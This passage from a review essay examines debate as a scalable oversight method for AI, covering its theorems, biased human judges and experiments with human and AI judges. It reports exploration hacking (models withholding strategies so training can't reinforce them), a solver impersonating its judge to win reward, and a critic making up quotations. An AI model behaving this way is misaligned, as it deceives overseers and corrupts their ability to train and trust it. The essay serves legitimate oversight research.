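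The estimate of n debates may be too low. Rewards in the last round can be as large as 1, and if they vary randomly on that scale, detecting an average difference of 1/n takes on the order of n² debates. In the example, that is again a million debates, although the protocol would still have a large advantage for larger c.

Both calculations assume that Alice sometimes plays honestly and well. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries, and here the model has to find the right answer, a stable way of splitting it into subclaims, and the right answers to all the subclaims together. Partial success may earn nothing. In FBS debate, for example, Alice loses immediately if she gives the right answer but supports it with an argument that is too sensitive.

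In the thread under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau wrote that current models already give strong reason to expect usable generalisation from questions with checkable answers to questions whose answers are harder to check. He thinks debate's practical relevance depends on how many resources it takes to make that generalisation more reliable.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, sets out what a developer would have to show about training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one requires that efficient models exist at a global equilibrium of the debate game, that training has settled into some local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is the global one. A theorem could prove that such models exist, and diminishing returns from further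 training would be evidence that training had settled.

They offer little for the last step. Equilibria are easy to compute in Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. They say there is significant uncertainty about whether stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, could reach the equilibrium in realistic time. One reason is that turning what a model has learned from examples into step-by-step arguments might take very large trees. They also have no good evidence that training wouldn't get stuck at a local minimum.

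Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn high reward so that training can't reinforce it. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The safety case therefore requires evidence that the models aren't passing up substantial reward, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't currently know how to get it. One of their early ideas is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. The test would also help with the weakness in judging success by Alice's payoff, because it shows whether further training could produce a better Bob. However, it can still miss a counterargument that Bob never tries.

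### When the debaters have to learn the judge

In Brown-Cohen's protocols, the debaters can query the human-judgement oracle or predict its answers. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that this leaves out most of the learning. They argue that debate is meant to be a training protocol, yet earlier work has largely analysed the game between debaters who already know how the judge decides. They also doubt that AI's advantage over people is mainly computational. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve an intractable problem, it has probably learned something about the cases nature produces.

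In their model, questions arrive one at a time. Alice proposes yes or no, she and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the true answers. The measure of success is how many wrong answers Alice proposes.

The results depend on what each debater tries to minimise. If Bob minimises the number of debates he would lose against the strongest possible Alice, always conceding counts as optimal, because an Alice with irrefutable arguments beats him whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues give an example with a single repeated question, where one of Alice's two arguments makes the judge rule correctly and the other lets Bob's reply decide the verdict. With probability 1/4, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. Bob concedes, so she has no reason ever to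 change. On average, she is therefore wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

They propose regret as the remedy, which for Bob counts only the debates he could have won. If Bob minimises regret, he refutes his opponent whenever he can, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5, however long the sequence. Ordinary training for wins might well avoid this failure too, since Bob gives up reward when he concedes a winnable debate.

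In another of their examples, opposed debaters fail even though both minimise regret. The debaters don't know the answer to one special question, but the judge's verdict on it reveals the truth whatever anyone argues. The answer to every other question is no, but Alice has to guess which of two arguments will defend it. An unlucky run of these other questions makes her lose half her debates, whatever strategy she uses. Guessing at random on the special question forever doesn't make this worst case any worse, so it also counts as optimal. If the special question comes up every time, she is wrong in half of the T rounds. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, because they remember the first verdict.

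Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case where learning "is impossible when the debaters act adversarially to each other", but their proof shows only that minimizing worst-case regret doesn't force Alice to learn. An adversarial Alice who remembered the first verdict would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake.

In their alternative, the debaters cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible, but a trainer couldn't reward that goal directly because the trainer doesn't know the true answers. Debate makes the models compete because they can't be assumed to aim to be right.

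The last group of results covers cooperating debaters whose judge sometimes rules wrongly. Let d now be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic debaters can't avoid when the judge is reliable. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which every learner must make on the order of dk mistakes if the judge rules wrongly in k rounds, and they give a randomised method whose expected number of mistakes is at most 16dk.

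Their construction has a single question and 4d possible arguments. If the answer is yes, exactly one of the arguments convinces the judge, and if it is no, none does. For d = 10, the debaters can test all 40 arguments in 20 rounds by testing two per round. If they alternate between proposing yes and no while they search, they make 10 mistakes. If the judge can wrongly reject the convincing argument up to five times, the debaters have to test every argument six times, which takes 120 rounds and leads to 60 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each attempt, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus smaller terms.

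These numbers don't apply directly to Brown-Cohen's protocols. The model puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too hard to find, don't arise. Its judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, whereas prover-estimator debate bases rewards on how far Bob's probabilities are off. The model also allows the questions and the misjudged rounds to come in the most damaging order, while the prover-estimator theorem averages over a fixed distribution of questions. But the complaint is fair, because Brown-Cohen's theorems don't cover how many debates it takes to learn what the judge will accept.

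An earlier paper, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), does have a convergence result. It treats debate as a game that two players repeat T times, each time choosing from N possible replies. If replies are 1,000 bits long, N is 2^1000, too many to list, so the players use an oracle that takes the opponent's past play, adds random noise to the payoffs and returns the best reply. With this oracle, a player's total regret grows only as √(T log N), and if both players learn this way, the record of their play approaches a form of equilibrium. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.01 per debate would take about seven million debates. Without the noise, regret can be of order √N, which is far too large to be useful.

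Chen and colleagues count each call to the oracle as a single step, however hard the best reply is to find, so their count leaves out much of the work that training would have to do. Convergence also applies to the whole history of play, not necessarily to the latest version of either model. Lechner and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the answer at equilibrium is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it is correct under their assumptions, but don't show how to reach the equilibrium.

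### Flaws that only Alice knows about

Gurkenglas, a commenter on the 2025 post, asked what happens if Alice plants a flaw that she can see and Bob can't. She could then steer the debate to the subclaim she knows is false and collect the reward for Bob's error. Gurkenglas expected there were reasons to rule this out but didn't see them in the post.

Irving replied that Alice and Bob have access to the same heuristics. The paper represents these as a set of functions that both can call. With language models, both sides would use the same model or similar ones. He admitted that the authors had failed to state this assumption explicitly, having worked with it for years. Irving thought that if Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him unless she is a much stronger or very different model.

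The proof relies on the same assumption, since it lets Bob run Alice's strategy as often as he needs. Developers would have to keep that assumption true during training. Alice and Bob receive opposite rewards, and if they have separate weights, each may learn things that the other doesn't. Sharing one set of weights would keep their knowledge aligned, but it would make exploration hacking harder to rule out, because a model that avoids certain counterarguments as Alice may also avoid them as Bob.

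### Experiments that trained debaters

Most experiments on debate use fixed models or people. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that most earlier experiments had used a single reading-comprehension dataset and simple protocols with little recursion. They listed as an open question whether training reliably reaches equilibrium. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to win debates against copies of themselves and reported that judges became more accurate, but their debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. That tests whether debate can pass on information, which is an easier test than whether it can expose a flaw in a long argument.

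The largest case of something like debate in training is DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a mathematics model that Li and colleagues cite. During its training, one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism. This is encouraging for adversarial checking as a source of reward, but it doesn't test the theorems, because the training used neither Bob's probabilities nor the sensitivity limit.

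Prover-estimator debate failed in its only direct test so far. Researchers used reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models under its rules, on long multiple-choice problems with known answers. They traced the failures to the trained models violating some of the theory's assumptions, and concluded that a lack of scale was not the only cause. In their view, the theory's guarantees describe what players do at equilibrium, and gradient training of language models doesn't behave as those guarantees require.

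## What happens when the judge is a real person?

In the basic version of doubly-efficient debate, the judge is never wrong and never changes an answer. Real people disagree with one another, and they also make some of the same mistakes. The 2023 theory can handle disagreement, though doing so takes very large resources, but it does little about shared mistakes.

### A judge whose answers vary

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended doubly-efficient debate to a judge whose answers vary at random. Each question has a probability of being answered yes, which one can think of as the share of people who would say yes. Alice claims that the whole procedure returns yes with probability at least 2/3. The debaters go through the procedure's T steps in order.

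1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as yes, given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, she records a yes for this step, and otherwise a no.
4. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then puts the question to people many times, and Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to her figure.

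If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it.

Steps 2 and 3 are a coin-flipping protocol. Without it, Alice could state every probability correctly and still record only the answers that suit her. If the copies return 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so a step with probability 0.75 becomes a yes. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is. Since neither copy sees the other's number, neither side can control the result.

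Small errors can still add up. If Alice shifts each of T probabilities by about 1/T, nobody will notice, but the final answer may change. The theorem therefore covers only procedures that are K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final yes changes by less than K × δ. Any procedure with T steps meets this condition with K of order T. But the number of human judgements grows as K², so debate saves work only when K is much smaller than √T.

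The paper sets d = 150K and has the judge collect 192 × d² × log 100 answers to the disputed question. Even for K = 1, that is about 19.9 million judgements, using the natural logarithm. The result must match Alice's figure to within 1/600. In the caffeine review, if she says that 75% of people would call a study's flaw clear, the poll result must fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

Under the theorem, this number stays the same however long the procedure is. But people who carried out the procedure directly would make at most one judgement per step, so with these constants, debate saves human effort only on procedures that need more than about 20 million judgements. The guarantee is also only that the honest side wins at least three times in five.

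The constants are larger than necessary. By ordinary sampling theory, about 600,000 answers are enough to estimate a probability near one half to within 1/600 with 99% confidence. The authors also verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs, using different constants, and they advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. Still, nobody could poll hundreds of thousands of people about each disputed step.

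Polling more people reduces only random variation. If nine people in ten share a mistaken idea of what makes a study flawed, 0.9 counts as the correct probability under the theorem, and a larger poll only estimates that figure more precisely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that human judgement is fallible and left open whether debate still works when the judge is wrong on some set of questions. In Lechner and colleagues' learning model, even a few misjudged rounds can multiply the debaters' mistakes.

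### A judge who is predictably wrong

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, asked what happens in prover-estimator debate if people always rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she can exploit the bias. Bob might protect himself by predicting what the judge will say, but Steiner thought Alice could then force him to contradict either the judge or himself, because the judge's probabilities don't have to be consistent.

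For example, suppose the judge agrees with any praise of a bridge 90% of the time. Alice claims that bridge A is stronger than bridge B and that B is stronger than A. Both can't be true, so Bob gives the combined claim probability zero. If he gives each subclaim 90% to match the judge, those probabilities imply that both are true at least 80% of the time, and Alice earns a reward for the inconsistency. If he stays consistent, he must give at least one subclaim 50% or less. Alice then pursues that subclaim, says his probability is too low, and expects to gain at least 0.4 times the stake when the judge rules.

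In reply to Steiner, Irving separated the question of whether the full computation is safe from the question of what training produces. He conceded that systematic bias can make the computation unsafe even before training is considered. He called this a big issue but thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025) had already sketched such a protocol in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that withstands errors in a fraction ε of the answers.

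A full list of marked questions would be far too long, so a saved copy of Bob does the marking. The copy considers one question at a time and is reset after each. The protocol also tests the copy on randomly drawn questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. Irving noted that the copy might have to work out a great deal in advance, and he was unsure how much the rule would achieve when the debaters have limited computing power.

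It is also hard to choose which questions to measure people's accuracy on. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. Developers could instead use the questions that debaters actually raise, which are easy to collect, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

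Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving suggested that teams with more expertise and time could roughly estimate how often the ordinary judge errs. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the system starts to make less progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second method chooses ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

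Wei Dai also worried that the rule could defeat an honest Alice. Only a tiny share of all possible answers may bear on any one question, so Bob might be able to overrule every relevant answer. With ε = 0.01 and a million equally likely questions, he could overrule 10,000 answers.

Irving's assumption doesn't cover Steiner's example, because a bias towards positive wording affects far more than a small fraction of questions. Irving hoped other methods could deal with errors whose location is known.

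### Experiments with human judges

The main experiments with human judges used simpler or older rules than Brown-Cohen's. Barnes and Christiano tested the 2018 proposal with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and made ambiguous statements, later claiming whichever meaning suited them. The researchers then required explicit claims and allowed cross-examination about earlier statements. These rules addressed the evasions but not the obfuscated arguments they encountered next.

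The experiments also showed that such debates are hard to judge. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the two sides' probabilities for the final subclaims differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

More recently, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge better after reading a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only supported research into them. In the main debate condition, they then read a debate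 between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

After a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). This is good evidence that hearing both sides helps. But guessing would give 50%, so debate only moved people from worse than guessing to somewhat better.

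Confident judgements were more reliable. Judges who stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements reached that level. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Each debate was about a simple factual claim, and nobody split it into subclaims, so this was a test of ordinary debate. Obfuscated arguments had little chance to arise.

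Human judges may also have an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and found that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't.

### Experiments with AI judges

Brown-Cohen has co-written two studies of ordinary debate with AI judges. In the first, from 2024, he worked with Zachary Kenton and others to test weaker language models as judges of debates between stronger ones. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did little better than letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

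In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also found that debate helped only when the judge was capable enough. In 14 of the 20 settings reviewed, at least 70% of the judges' errors were cases of accepting a wrong answer. A dishonest Alice could exploit a bias like that, and averaging more verdicts from the same judge wouldn't remove it.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, with mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate.

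They also tested a suggestion by Voudouris and others that diverse juries might protect debate from judges' systematic errors. Going from three AI judges to seven made no reliable difference. In three-judge panels that all used the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7%. Mixed-model panels showed the reverse pattern, but with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel was not statistically significant. This fits the earlier point about correlated evidence, that adding judges who share the same errors doesn't help much.

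Brown-Cohen's second study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), trained the debaters. It used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. The solver was a Gemini model trained on mathematics problems, and the judge was a weaker Gemini model. When the solver trained alone, it soon learned to fool the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it was impersonating the judge or a critic about 90% of the time.

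The researchers then had the same model play a critic, Bob, who gained whatever share of the judge's votes Alice lost. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters when the trainer has no known answers to use in deciding when to stop.

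However, Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, he wrote at great length and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, Bob often made up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

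They also tested whether Bob could convince the judge of the truth. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when they trained him to do only that, but he made slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A debater may know the truth and still be unable to persuade the judge of it.

The failed test of prover-estimator debate, Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), also used commercial language models in place of a human judge. Its debaters had one to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The protocol gives Bob the negative of Alice's reward, but in an important departure, Guan and Hou trained him to match the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. With the smallest model, his accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's strategy hardly changed during training. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim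 they were meant to support, and the rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the protocol. Because the debaters were so weak and Bob's rewards were altered, it is only slight evidence about how capable models would behave under the published rules. It also doesn't test human judges.

### How reliable should a judge be?

In the thread under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that later scalable oversight experiments had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. He thought that, as a result, too little empirical work had gone into the details of the problem.

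Barnes agreed and asked for better-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted a higher standard of success, which was that the judge reach the right answer with very high reliability. She argued that experiments looking for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need many cases, so each case has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said he had recently made the same point to Pfau, and that this standard set Barnes's own experiments apart from some later ones.

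Carro and colleagues' results show why the standard matters. Judge accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is statistically significant, but a judge who is wrong 42% of the time is too unreliable for overseeing a powerful system.

Showing high reliability also takes many debates. If judges get 29 out of 29 right, we can be 95% confident that their reliability is above 90%. Showing that it is above 99% with the same confidence takes 299 correct verdicts out of 299, which would be expensive if trained judges spend hours on each debate.

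### Could partial success make people overconfident?

Even a perfectly reliable verdict would leave some risks open. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a debate conveys to the judge.

A more general worry concerns methods that only partly work. If debate does well in tests, developers may trust their systems in unfamiliar situations, release stronger ones sooner or put less effort into safer approaches. The added risk could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

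One answer is that the same reasoning would count against seat belts. In most fields, safety measures have lowered overall risk even without much thought about whether people would respond by taking more risks. But AI may be different, because developers can build systems they don't understand, and a single failure could be irreversible. The argument is a reason to publish debate's known failures along with its successes, but it doesn't show that work on debate is harmful on balance.

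Irving shares part of this concern. In his reply to Steiner, he noted that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Judges who want a scheme to work would have much the same bias as in Steiner's example.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote with Bowkis, Buhl and others, argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if they aren't trying to sabotage the research. One reason is that optimisation pressure leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper adds that debate may not solve this problem, because it lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share errors.
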